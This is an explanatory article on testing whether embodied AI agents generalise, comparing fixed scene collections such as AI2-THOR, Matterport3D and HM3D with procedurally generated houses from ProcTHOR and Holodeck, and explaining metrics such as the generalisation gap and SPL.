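# Procedurally generated and fixed scenes as tests of whether agents generalise

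## What it means to test an agent on scenes it has not seen

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. A typical example is a household robot, and researchers often train and test such robots in simulation before using them in homes. They compare agents with benchmarks, which are standard tests that different groups can run. Many benchmarks place the agent in new scenes, because a robot that works only in the homes where it trained is of little use. A scene is one complete simulated place, including its walls, objects, materials and lighting. Some benchmarks use a fixed collection of scenes that artists built or that camera crews scanned from real buildings. Others use procedural generation, in which a program called a scene generator produces new scenes from a specification and random choices, with no practical limit on the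 number.

A robot might practise finding the mug in twenty simulated kitchens until it succeeds in all of them. In a twenty-first kitchen, it might then roll to the counter beside the sink, where the mug stood in several of the training kitchens, and stop in front of a kettle. The robot could have achieved its perfect training score by learning to search, which involves scanning the counters, recognising a mug from an odd angle and moving on when a surface is empty. It could also have learned twenty routes, plus enough visual cues to pick the right one from the first camera image. Either method would score 100% in the training kitchens, so no amount of further testing there can tell them apart.

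Twenty is a realistic number of training scenes. The first version of AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, had 120 rooms, 30 of them kitchens. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) assigned 20 of those kitchens to training, five to validation (checks during development) and five to the final test. Work on real robots has often been less strict. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *$\pi_{0.5}$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) remarked that researchers commonly evaluate these models in environments that match the training data, and they tested their own in three real homes outside the training set.

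A policy is the rule an agent learns for turning observations into actions. A scene's layout is the arrangement of its rooms and objects, regardless of their appearance. An asset is a 3D model of a single object, such as a mug or fridge, that can appear in many scenes. A seed is the number that fixes a generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same scene.

An episode is one attempt at one task from a given start in a given scene. Much of the research concerns object navigation, the task of finding and reaching an object of a named category in an unfamiliar scene. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) specifies an episode of this task by the scene, the agent's starting position and orientation, and the goal category, such as "chair". One scene can therefore yield thousands of episodes. For example, using a thousand new starting positions in the twenty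 training kitchens creates a thousand new episodes without adding any scenes.

This is why Anderson and colleagues wanted researchers to report how much exposure an agent had to the test environment before the test. The protocols they reviewed ranged from no exposure, to a few minutes of exploration, to days or weeks of training in the test scene itself.

### A family of environments

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the standard description of one environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. For the mug robot, a state is the position of the robot and of everything in the kitchen, the actions are moving, turning and stopping, and the reward might be 1 for stopping at the mug and 0 otherwise.

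One such process describes one kitchen. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to a family of processes by adding a context, $c$. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device, and whose operator has to choose what to show without knowing who is visiting. Each context $c$ selects one process, $M(c)$, from the family. All the processes share the same states and actions, and $c$ stays the same throughout an episode.

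Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this contextual Markov decision process to describe tests of generalisation. The context can be a seed, a scene number or a list of settings such as object colours and camera angle. Whichever it is, it determines the scene. A benchmark then needs two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. For the mug robot, $C_{\text{train}}$ holds kitchens 1 to 20 and $C_{\text{test}}$ holds kitchens 26 to 30, with 21 to 25 reserved for validation. The score on either set is the expected return:

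$$R(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[R(\pi, M(c))\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(\pi, M(c))$ is the total reward it collects in scene $c$, averaged over episodes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes drawn from $C$. With five equally likely test kitchens, $\mathbb{E}$ is the plain average of five scores. With a generator, $C$ may hold more scenes than anyone could run, so the tester has to estimate the average from a sample. The goal is to maximise this average on $C_{\text{test}}$ with a policy trained only on $C_{\text{train}}$. Researchers call such a test zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test benchmark's own data.

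The formalism does not guarantee that this is possible. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to design families in which an agent cannot generalise to new contexts without prior knowledge of them. The mug robot would face this problem if every test kitchen hid its mugs behind a kind of panel that no training kitchen had. Generalisation always depends on some assumption about what the training and test sets share, and benchmark designers often leave that assumption unstated.

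### The generalisation gap

The most direct measure of the mug robot's problem is the generalisation gap, the return on training scenes minus the return on held-out scenes, those kept out of training and used only for testing:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

If the robot succeeds in 90% of episodes in its training kitchens and 55% in new ones, the gap is 90 − 55 = 35 percentage points. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used an early version of this formula, subtracting the average return over 100 test seeds from the average return over the training seeds.

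Because the gap is a difference, it carries no information about how good the policy is. Here is the mug robot beside two other policies, all with invented figures:

| Policy | Training kitchens | New kitchens | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug robot | 90% | 55% | 35 |
| Weaker robot | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Random movement | 2% | 2% | 0 |

An agent that moves at random has almost no gap between its training and test scores, because it does badly on both. Something similar happens with trained agents in Procgen, a set of 16 video-game-like environments whose levels (a level is one playable map) come from a generator. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) noted in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that the gap in some of these games was small only because agents did badly on both training and test levels.

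Kirk and colleagues argue that someone taking an algorithm into a new setting may prefer the smaller gap even at a lower test score, since performance in use is then less likely to fall far below performance in training. This argument has some merit where an unexpected drop in performance does more harm than mediocre work. It is less persuasive for finding mugs, because the weaker robot, despite its smaller gap, still fails more often in new kitchens. They still recommend putting test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties.

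The gap is also misleading when the two sets differ in difficulty. If the new kitchens are twice the size of the old ones, part of the 35-point gap comes from longer searches and would exist even if the robot had memorised nothing.

### Success rate and SPL

The percentages above are success rates, meaning the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded. The definition of success depends on the benchmark. Anderson and colleagues insisted that the agent end the episode with a dedicated action, so that an agent that merely passes the goal gets no credit. Batra and colleagues kept that rule for object navigation and suggested, as a starting point, that the agent should stop within 1 metre of the object's surface. For agents that follow written instructions through a building, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives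 a typical threshold of 3 metres. Success rates measured under different rules are not comparable. Some researchers give partial credit in tasks with several steps. Black and colleagues, for example, gave a score of roughly 50% for putting half the dishes in the sink.

Success rate ignores wasted movement, so navigation benchmarks usually add SPL, short for success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues introduced:

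$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all episodes of }\; s \times \frac{d}{\max(d, a)}$$

For each episode, $s$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $a$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that walks 8 metres to a mug when the shortest path is 6 metres scores 6/8 = 0.75, and an agent that never reaches the mug scores 0.

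An average SPL of 0.5 can come from an agent that succeeds half the time by perfect routes, or from one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Reporting success rate alongside SPL distinguishes the two. Batra and colleagues also fault SPL for giving an agent that stops just outside the permitted distance the same score of 0 as one that never moved, and for not penalising turning on the spot.

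The warning against comparing SPL across datasets also applies to tests with new scenes. A 1-metre detour on a 2-metre path gives an SPL of 2/3, or about 0.67, while the same detour on a 20-metre path gives 20/21, or about 0.95. If the training scenes are single rooms and the test scenes are whole houses, SPL can change for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned.

### Where the test scenes come from

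A benchmark designer can supply test scenes in three ways. The oldest is a fixed set of scenes, which people build by hand, as in AI2-THOR, or scan from real buildings, as in Matterport3D. Matterport3D contains scans of 90 buildings, with a standard split of 61 for training, 11 for validation and 18 for testing.

A designer can also create a frozen sample by running a generator once, storing the scenes and giving every agent the same ones. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, built a generator of houses and published 10,000 of them for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Under live sampling, the generator keeps running and draws new scenes during training or testing. Cobbe and colleagues used live sampling for testing in Procgen. The agent trains on a limited number of levels, 500 by default, and then plays levels drawn from everything the generator can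 produce. That pool includes the training levels, but they are such a small share of it that they hardly affect the score.

A stored set of 10,000 generated houses is a fixed scene set, even if its generator could produce many more. Deitke and colleagues estimate that theirs can produce over 100 billion layouts, but an agent that trains on the stored sample sees the same 10,000 houses repeatedly and can in principle memorise them, as the mug robot memorised its kitchens. Developers who check their agents against the same 1,000 test houses for years can likewise end up tuning to them. Stored samples do stay in use for years. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of simulated environments for robots, includes 12,000 procedurally generated houses with the same division into 10,000, 1,000 and 1,000.

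Whether a test is frozen or live depends on how people use the generator. For example, a live test becomes frozen once someone publishes its list of seeds.

Readers also need to check which scenes a score comes from. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,500 simulated kitchens for initial training and 10 separate target kitchens. In one experiment, the robot attempts a group of tasks labelled "unseen" zero-shot, but in the training kitchens, so only the tasks are new. Another experiment takes place in the 10 target kitchens, but most of the policies in it have also trained on demonstrations recorded there. Only the policy that received just the initial training is tested in kitchens it has not seen.

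### New scenes from the same source or from a different one

A scene the agent has not seen may still be much like the ones it trained on. The 1,000 ProcTHOR test houses, for example, come from the same program as the 10,000 training houses. Deitke and colleagues also published ArchitecTHOR, ten houses that artists designed by hand only for testing, which test a ProcTHOR-trained agent on houses from a different source.

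A good same-source result shows that the agent has not just memorised individual scenes. The agent may still depend on patterns in how the generator builds them. ProcTHOR, for example, follows placement rules such as keeping fridges against walls. A policy that looks for fridges only along walls would do equally well in training and test houses, but would miss a fridge in the middle of a real kitchen. A different-source test can expose this kind of dependence, though a poor score is hard to interpret because layouts, assets, materials and lighting may all have changed at once.

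Researchers disagree about whether test scenes should come from the same source as training scenes. Batra and colleagues recommended that both come from the same distribution of buildings, for example homes. Kirk and colleagues treat same-source and different-source tests as legitimate but distinct problems, and they count the move from simulation to a real robot as a different-source test. For a household robot trained in simulation, the different-source test ultimately matters more, because the robot will work in real homes that the generator did not produce.

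Some experiments test agents both within and outside the range they trained on. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses simple simulated machines whose contexts are physical properties, such as the length of a pole the agent must balance. It trains agents on 20 contexts, then tests them on 20 others from the same range and 20 from outside it, with ten attempts in each.

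### Evidence about training scenes and evidence about test scenes

Much of the research on generated and fixed scenes varies the training scenes and keeps the test the same. Black and colleagues trained versions of their robot policy on data from different numbers of locations, ranging from 3 to 104, and tested them all in the same unfamiliar rooms. They also tested a control version trained on data from the test homes. *SceneBloom* (2026) compares several sources of training houses, both generated and scanned, by testing every policy in the same held-out scans of real buildings. Both designs are sound ways to find out what to train on.

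They do not show which scenes make a good test. Scenes are good for training if agents learn something useful in them, and good for testing if scores in them predict scores in the places where the agents will work, or at least put agents in the right order. A scene can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. A robot might learn to search thoroughly in kitchens with mugs scattered at random over floors and shelves, but tests in those kitchens might rank robots wrongly, because knowing where people keep mugs would not improve a robot's score. Ten faithful copies of real kitchens might be enough to rank robots well but far too few to train them.

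Direct evidence about test scenes requires the opposite design, which holds the agents constant and changes the test. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a scanned replica of it, then checked whether the models that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. They stated that they were asking about testing and took no position on training. Kim and colleagues likewise compared the simulated and real scores of the same policies.

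Experiments on training scenes are still relevant to tests, but only indirectly. If a policy trained in 3 homes does worse in a new home than one trained in 104, homes probably differ in ways that affect the robot's performance, and a test in only a few homes is likely to miss some of those differences. This inference is reasonable, but varying the number of training homes doesn't measure how much a small test misses.

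## How fixed scene collections are built and used as tests

The makers of a fixed scene set do nearly all their work before any agent runs in it. Artists can design the scenes, camera operators can scan real buildings, or designers can rebuild real homes out of 3D models. The choice affects both how the scenes look and what an agent can do in them, such as whether a robot can open a cupboard and look inside.

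### Artist-built scenes

3D artists built the 120 rooms of AI2-THOR, which later papers call AI2-iTHOR, from photographs. *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early stage of the project, when the artists had finished 32 rooms with textures and lighting similar to those in their reference images. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) presented the full set of 120 single rooms, which are kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

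Each object in these rooms is a separate model with its own states, so an agent can open the microwave, slice the bread or turn on the tap. Kolve and colleagues argued that manual design also avoids the bias of automatically generated scenes. It does avoid the bias of a generator's placement rules, but the artists' habits and the choice of photographs can introduce other biases.

*RoboTHOR* (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020) used more modular scenes. Artists created a library of furniture, objects and building parts, then assembled 89 small apartments from it. The team also built 14 of the apartments physically, using lightweight wall panels and mostly IKEA furniture in a space of 8.8 by 3.9 metres. They could change the space from one apartment to another in about 30 minutes, and estimated that the materials cost roughly $10,000.

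The 89 apartments share only 22 wall layouts. Two apartments with the same layout differ in their furniture and in what each room is for, so a bedroom in one might be an office in the other. A tester can count them as two scenes or as variations on one, depending on what the tester wants to vary.

In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke and colleagues describe the RoboTHOR apartments as dorm-sized and maze-like. They had the ten ArchitecTHOR houses built to look more like real homes, with five for validation and five for testing. The validation houses have four to eight rooms and a typical floor area of 111 square metres.

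### Scanned buildings

*Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes the scanning process in the most detail. An operator sets up a tripod with three colour cameras and three depth cameras, which measure the distance to each surface. The rig turns to six positions and takes 18 images, which together form one panorama. The operator then moves the tripod about 2.5 metres and repeats the process until the panoramas cover the whole walkable floor, marking windows and mirrors in a tablet app. Software calculates where each image was taken and combines the images into a textured mesh, a surface of small triangles with the photographs laid over it. The dataset covers 90 buildings, mostly homes, with an average of 120 panoramas each.

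Gibson is larger, but its scans are more uneven in quality. *Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) offered scans of 572 buildings with 1,447 floors. A later manual inspection rated only 106 of the scans acceptable, and many navigation researchers use only that subset, called Gibson 4+.

Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) put much of their effort into selecting scans for the *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*. Fifteen volunteers rated each scan in a larger pool from 1 to 5 after looking for holes, sparse furniture and closed doors that cut off rooms. Three experts then picked 1,000 from the highest-rated scans, keeping a mixture of building heights. The collection covers 38 countries, and its buildings have between 1 and 93 rooms. Selection and release took more than 800 hours, or about 48 minutes per building, not counting the scanning.

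Labelling a building takes far longer than scanning it. A scan doesn't record which triangles belong to a chair, so it can't be used on its own to score an agent sent to find one. For *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2022), more than 20 annotators marked the objects in 216 of the HM3D buildings. The work took over 14,200 hours, or about 66 hours per building. For object navigation, the usable size of HM3D is therefore closer to 216 buildings than to 1,000.

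### What scans leave out

Xia and colleagues reported that shiny surfaces and small objects often come out badly in depth camera scans or are missing altogether. Scanned walls can also have holes. An agent might see a chair in the next room through such a hole and head straight for the door, whereas in the real building the wall would hide the chair.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how common these defects are. They placed a virtual camera at points one metre apart, turned it to face four directions at each, and counted a view as faulty if more than 5% of its pixels were missing. Fewer than 5% of views were faulty in 560 of the 1,000 HM3D buildings, compared with 175 buildings in the full Gibson set. HM3D is a clear improvement, but at least 5% of views were faulty in its other 440 buildings.

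A more basic limit is that the scan is one continuous surface. The mug, the counter and the cupboard door are all part of the same mesh, so the robot can't pick up the mug or open the door. To make an object movable, someone has to cut it out of the mesh and fill the hole it leaves. Xia and colleagues add that scans contain no information about materials, so a simulator can't use them to work out properties such as friction. These limits matter little for tests of navigation, but they rule out most tests of household work.

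### Homes rebuilt from 3D models

HSSD-200 contains 211 houses furnished with separate objects. The houses come from Floorplanner, a website for designing interiors, where estate agents had recreated most of them from real properties. Professional artists had modelled the furniture, often after specific products. Khanna, Mao and colleagues licensed this material and converted it for use in simulation (*Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*).

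Much of the conversion was done by hand. Four graduate students identified 1,791 models that contained several objects, such as a dining table with its chairs and plates, and split most of them into separate objects. Another 2,883 models had to be rotated to face a consistent direction, and the students also checked every object's category. Researchers can add or remove a chair in the finished houses without leaving a hole in the floor.

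RoboCasa365 extends the method by combining layouts with styles. Nasiriany and colleagues found 50 homes for sale on Zillow, an American property site, and modelled kitchens that follow their floor plans as closely as possible. They also designed 50 styles, each a selection of appliances, fittings and textures. The fridges, ovens and dishwashers all open. Pairing every layout with every style produces the 2,500 training kitchens, which therefore share only 50 floor plans.

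The table below counts every scene, including those in hidden test sets. Splits are in the order training, validation, test unless marked otherwise.

| Collection | Maker | Method | Scenes | What an agent can change | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR | Allen Institute for AI and universities | Artists, from photographs | 120 single rooms | Objects move, open, switch on | Varies between papers |
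| RoboTHOR | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Artists, from an asset library | 89 apartments | Objects are separate models | 60 / 15 / 14 (4 for development, 10 for the final test) |
| ArchitecTHOR | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Artists | 10 houses | Objects move, open, switch on | 0 / 5 / 5 |
| Gibson | Stanford, Berkeley | Scans | 572 buildings (106 in Gibson 4+) | Nothing | 72 training, 14 test in a common setup |
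| Matterport3D | Princeton, Stanford, Technical University of Munich | Scans | 90 buildings | Nothing | 61 / 11 / 18 |
| HM3D | Facebook AI Research and universities | Scans | 1,000 buildings | Nothing | 800 / 100 / 100 |
| HM3D-Semantics | Meta AI and universities | Object labels on HM3D scans | 216 buildings | Nothing | 145 / 36 / 35 |
| HSSD-200 | Simon Fraser, Georgia Tech, Meta AI | Real homes rebuilt from models | 211 houses | Objects are separate models | 122 used for training |
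| RoboCasa365 | University of Texas at Austin, NVIDIA | Real floor plans combined with designed styles | 2,510 kitchens | Objects move, appliances open | 2,500 training, 10 target |

Other papers give different numbers for the same collections. Khanna and colleagues list 181 labelled HM3D buildings and 75 RoboTHOR apartments because they leave out the test scenes, 35 in HM3D and 14 in RoboTHOR. *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025), a survey, lists 106 scenes for the high-quality part of Gibson. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) uses the labelled HM3D buildings but treats each floor as a separate scene.

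### Why designers split by scene

Designers first divide the scenes into training and test groups, then create episodes within each group. If they instead shuffled all the episodes from 30 kitchens and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly all the test episodes would take place in kitchens where the robot had already practised.

For each episode, Yadav and colleagues first picked one of six goal categories at random, such as a bed or a plant. They then picked a random starting point from which the agent could reach the goal, between 1 and 30 metres from the nearest such object. They created about 7.2 million training episodes in 145 buildings, 1,072 validation episodes in 36 and 1,000 test episodes in 35. The *Gibson* setup in *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) also uses different buildings for training (72) and testing (14).

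Training and test sets with different scenes can still share objects, because artist-built scenes often reuse the same 3D models. An agent might be tested in a new room that contains a sofa it saw in training. RoboTHOR's 14 test apartments share no objects or wall layouts with the other 75, but its training and validation apartments use the same 15 wall layouts. A good validation score is therefore weaker evidence than a good test score that an agent can handle unfamiliar floor plans. In RoboCasa365, the target kitchens share no appliances, fittings or textures with the training kitchens.

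A split also works only if everyone uses the same one. Anderson and colleagues put 20 of the 30 AI2-THOR kitchens into training. Kim and colleagues divide the 120 AI2-THOR rooms, which include those kitchens, into 48 for training, 48 for validation and 24 for testing. If they spread the four room types evenly, their split has 12 training kitchens and 18 held-out kitchens, and at least eight of the held-out kitchens are ones Anderson and colleagues trained on. An agent trained on the older split would have an unfair advantage on the newer test.

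### Hidden test scenes

Anyone can train in a public test scene, deliberately or by accident, so challenge organisers publish the training and validation scenes but keep the test scenes on their own server. Teams submit the agent itself, and the organisers run it in the hidden scenes and return a score. Teams can't download the test inputs and send back answers, as they can in a photo-recognition contest, because what an agent sees next depends on where it has just moved.

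RoboTHOR applied the idea to physical rooms. Researchers elsewhere could run their agents on the project's robot over the internet, and a scheduler stopped two groups from using it at once. The project kept ten apartments as a blind test.

Each returned score still reveals a little about the hidden scenes. A team that submits fifty versions of its agent and keeps the best one has, in effect, tuned it to those scenes without seeing them. The challenge format that Batra and colleagues describe has two test phases. The first feeds a public leaderboard, and the second decides the winners, who are announced at a workshop along with their results. This limits the tuning, provided that teams get few attempts in the second phase. A challenge can draw many submissions. The Habitat object-navigation challenge received 400 in 2021 and 1,022 in 2022, when it adopted the labelled HM3D buildings.

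### The case for a fixed set

If two agents are tested in different houses, one may score better because its houses were easier. A fixed set avoids this problem because every agent, including one built years later, is tested in the same rooms. But saving a sample of generated scenes and reusing it has the same advantage, so comparability alone can't justify the labour of building or scanning homes.

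A better reason is that a person can walk through all ten ArchitecTHOR houses and check that every goal is reachable and every label correct, which nobody will do for 10,000 generated houses. Such checks find mistakes. When Yadav and colleagues toured their buildings in simulation, they looked for errors such as a dishwasher labelled as a washing machine, which would cause an agent to fail the test even if it found the right object. They also identified 14 buildings without bedrooms and confirmed that these were offices, shops and other commercial spaces, which matters for a test of homes.

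Carefully built rooms also do better in physical checks, but how much better depends on what they are compared with. Kim and colleagues tested whether doors, drawers and other hinged or sliding parts could move through at least 70% of their range. The pass rate was 99.1% in the hand-built rooms, 97.4% in houses from a rule-based generator, and 65.2% in scenes laid out with the help of a language model.

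The strongest argument for scans and recreations is that they capture details of real homes that nobody had to specify, such as a laundry basket left in the hallway. A procedural generator places objects by rules its programmers wrote. A few dozen scans or recreations may therefore predict how a robot will do in real homes better than thousands of generated scenes.

### What it costs

Collections with this fidelity contain few scenes, and adding more is slow. At 66 hours per building, labelling another 100 HM3D scans would take about 6,600 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person. The five ArchitecTHOR test houses can't cover many kinds of home, however well the artists made them.

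Fixed tests can also become too easy to separate good agents from better ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that agents trained on HM3D reached the goal in every Gibson test episode when given its coordinates, and suggested retiring that set of episodes. These agents had not trained in Gibson buildings, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Harder episodes in the same buildings could restore the difficulty, but researchers would already have worked with those buildings for years.

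Periodically replacing the hidden scenes would help with reuse. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this rotation among the maintenance costs of a benchmark, along with documentation, licensing and running the leaderboard. However, rotation needs spare scenes, which hand-built collections lack.

### Old and new collections in 2025 and 2026

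Researchers still build new tests on old scenes. *Vision to Geometry* introduced a benchmark in the labelled HM3D buildings in which an agent carries out a sequence of tasks in the same place and can benefit from remembering it. SceneBloom also tests its policies in scans of real buildings. Nine years after the hand-built AI2-THOR rooms appeared, Kim and colleagues preferred them for opening and closing tasks because the kitchens have many cabinets and drawers.

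Newer collections have expanded their tasks much faster than their test scenes. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) has 1,000 household activities, ten times as many as its predecessor, while the number of scenes rose from 15, all houses, to 50, including shops, restaurants and offices. RoboCasa365 has 365 tasks and far more training kitchens than the 120 scenes of *RoboCasa* (2024), but its ten target kitchens reuse layouts and styles from *RoboCasa*.

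Harder tasks keep a benchmark from becoming too easy. When Nasiriany and colleagues tested four recent robot policies in the RoboCasa365 training kitchens, the best, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 20% of attempts on average.

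## How a scene generator builds a house, step by step

ProcTHOR, the best-known generator of simulated homes, builds a house in stages, with random choices at each one. This section follows a single house with a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, an example Deitke and colleagues also use.

### The floor plan

A person first writes a room specification, which lists the rooms and groups them in a tree. The example house has two branches, one for the bedroom and bathroom and one for the kitchen and living room. Rooms on the same branch must connect directly, so the bedroom opens onto the bathroom and the kitchen onto the living room. Another connection joins the two halves of the house. The specification can list rooms that this connection should avoid, such as the bathroom, so that people don't have to walk through them to reach the other half.

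The specification also gives each room and branch a weight that sets its relative size. If the two branches have equal weights, each gets about half the house. If the bedroom has a weight of 3 and the bathroom a weight of 2, the bedroom gets about 60% of their half.

The generator next draws the outer walls. For a house with $n$ rooms, the length and width are whole numbers of metres between $3\sqrt{n} - 1.5$ and $3\sqrt{n} + 1.5$. With four rooms the range is 4.5 to 7.5, so each side is 5, 6 or 7 metres long. The generator then cuts rectangles out of the corners so that the outline is not always a plain box. A four-room house gets two or three cuts on average, and larger houses get more.

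Suppose the generator draws a floor of 6 by 6 metres and makes two cuts, which remove 2 and 4 square metres. It then divides the remaining 30 square metres recursively, following the tree. The first split produces two halves of about 15 square metres each. The second divides one half into a bedroom of 9 square metres and a bathroom of 6, and the third divides the other half into a kitchen and a living room.

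Finally, the generator enlarges the whole plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2. A factor of 2 doubles the length of every wall and quadruples every area, so the house now covers 120 square metres and its bathroom 24. Few real homes have a bathroom that size. The designers enlarged the plans to give agents space to move, and capped the factor at 2.2 because larger ones often left too much empty floor. A good score in these houses is therefore weak evidence that a robot can squeeze past the furniture in a small flat.

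The generator then connects the rooms. It leaves out the wall between the kitchen and living room 37.5% of the time, puts in an empty door frame 37.5% of the time, and installs a door the other 25%. The bedroom and bathroom always get doors. The generator places each door at a random point along its wall, and if two open doors would collide, it may move one or reverse the way it opens. The front door goes in the kitchen or living room and stays shut.

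Every room gets a light near the ceiling, and a single distant light acts as the sun. The time of day sets the sun's colour and angle, along with the view through the windows. The views come from 22 panoramic photographs of Seattle and San Francisco, and 16 of them show midday, so evening light is relatively rare.

### Furniture, groups and clutter

The designers wrote placement rules for types of object, such as "fridge", and every 3D model of a fridge follows the same rules, so adding another model requires no new ones. Each type has a weight for each kind of room, from 0 if it never appears there (a fridge in a bathroom) to 3 if it nearly always does (a bed in a bedroom). Other rules state whether a type may stand in a corner, along a wall or in the middle of a room, and whether a room can hold more than one. Deitke and colleagues call these rules soft annotations, and they leave an object's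 exact position to chance.

The generator furnishes one room at a time. In a bedroom, it divides the free floor into rectangles and picks one, with an 80% chance of picking the largest. If that rectangle is in a corner, it selects only from objects that are allowed in a bedroom corner and fit with half a metre of clear floor in front. It might randomly select a bed, which it places with its back to a wall. It then subtracts the bed and the clear strip from the free floor and starts again. Most rooms go through this loop seven times. About one room in 200 goes through it only once and stays nearly bare.

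ProcTHOR has 18 semantic asset groups, sets of objects that it places together, such as a dining table with four chairs or a bed with two pillows. If it placed every object separately, dining chairs would end up scattered around the walls. Each group specifies how its objects are arranged, and the generator chooses the models. For the dining group, it picks a table at random and then a chair, and it can use the same chair model in every position so that the set matches. It measures the chairs' positions from the edge of the table, so they sit further out around a larger table. If two objects still overlap, it discards the selection and draws another.

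A few groups can produce many combinations. For example, a group with a television stand, a television, a sofa and an armchair, each with 30 possible models, has 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 versions, and the seats face the television in all of them.

The generator then adds wall objects. It puts windows only in outside walls and only where no furniture stands. It may hang a painting above a low cabinet but not behind a fridge. A living room that has no television yet will probably get one on the wall.

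The generator places small objects on the furniture last, including most of the things a household robot has to find. To decide what belongs on a kitchen counter, the designers counted how often each type of object appeared on each type of furniture in the hand-built rooms of AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR. If artists had put a mug on 30 of 100 counters, the probability would start at 0.30. The generator adds 0.20 for most kinds of furniture, a bonus for certain objects, and a number between −0.3 and 0.1 that it draws once per house to make some houses tidier than others. If it drew −0.05, it would try to put a mug on a counter with probability 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.45. It tries up to five positions and leaves the mug out if it fits in none of them.

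This step passes the artists' habits on to the generated houses. An agent that learns in ProcTHOR where to look for mugs has partly learned where AI2-THOR's artists put them. Most of the 3D models also come from AI2-THOR. The AI2-iTHOR rooms are therefore a less independent test of that agent than they appear to be. The designers also set some of the bonuses by hand to put more target objects in each house, which may make searching easier than in a real home.

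Finally, the generator assigns materials. It gives each room's walls either a common paint colour or a texture such as brick or tile, and in about a third of houses the walls are the same in every room. It can also change objects' materials each time the scene loads, so one layout can look different from episode to episode. It swaps materials only between objects of the same category, so an apple can't get an orange's texture.

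### What "endless" means

Deitke and colleagues generated their 10,000 training houses in one hour on a workstation with four graphics cards, or about 0.36 seconds per house. The houses have 1 to 10 rooms, and all come from just 16 room specifications.

The generator can keep combining floor plans, objects, positions, materials and lights into new houses without running out, but only within the limits set by its rules and asset library. Every house in the published set has one storey, for example, so a robot could train on a million more without encountering a staircase. The number of possible houses is also a poor measure of how much they differ, because moving one painting creates a new house.

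People can extend the range of scenes a generator builds by writing new specifications and rules. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed ProcTHOR, shows classrooms, libraries and offices on the project's page and has published the generator's code. But somebody has to work out what belongs in each new kind of place, and later researchers tried to use language models for that work.

### Generators guided by language models

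*Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to design scenes from a short description, such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat". GPT-4 proposes the rooms and their dimensions, then the materials, doors and windows, and then a list of objects with approximate sizes. Software finds the closest match for each object in a library of about 50,000 digital models, most of them from the online collection Objaverse.

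GPT-4 specifies spatial relations, such as the coffee table being in front of the sofa, but not the furniture's exact positions. It uses ten types of relation, including "near", "face to" and "on top of". A conventional search program turns the relations into geometric conditions and looks for positions that meet them. The program may break some of these conditions if it can't satisfy them all, but it must keep objects inside the room and prevent them from colliding. After 30 seconds, it returns the layout that satisfies the most relations.

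An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this division of labour. They arranged the same objects in four ways and asked people to rank the results. Each method's score was the average of 1 divided by its rank, so a method always ranked first would score 1 and one always ranked last would score 0.25. Layouts from the stated relations scored 0.706. When GPT-4 supplied the coordinates, the layouts scored 0.364, no better than random placement at 0.369, because objects often overlapped or stuck out of the room. Lining everything up along the walls scored 0.645, and in kitchens it did as well as using the stated relations.

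The researchers also showed people overhead images of 120 pairs of rooms, one from Holodeck and one from ProcTHOR with access to the same models. People preferred Holodeck's room overall in 64.4% of judgements, but they were judging how the rooms looked from above, so this doesn't show that Holodeck's rooms test robots better. Holodeck's larger contribution is its range. Yang and colleagues had it generate 52 kinds of place, from bakeries to casinos, without writing rules for any of them. In 28 of these, its scenes got higher ratings than ProcTHOR's homes. It did worse on places with complex layouts, such as restaurants, and on those that need unusual equipment, such as a dentist's X-ray machine.

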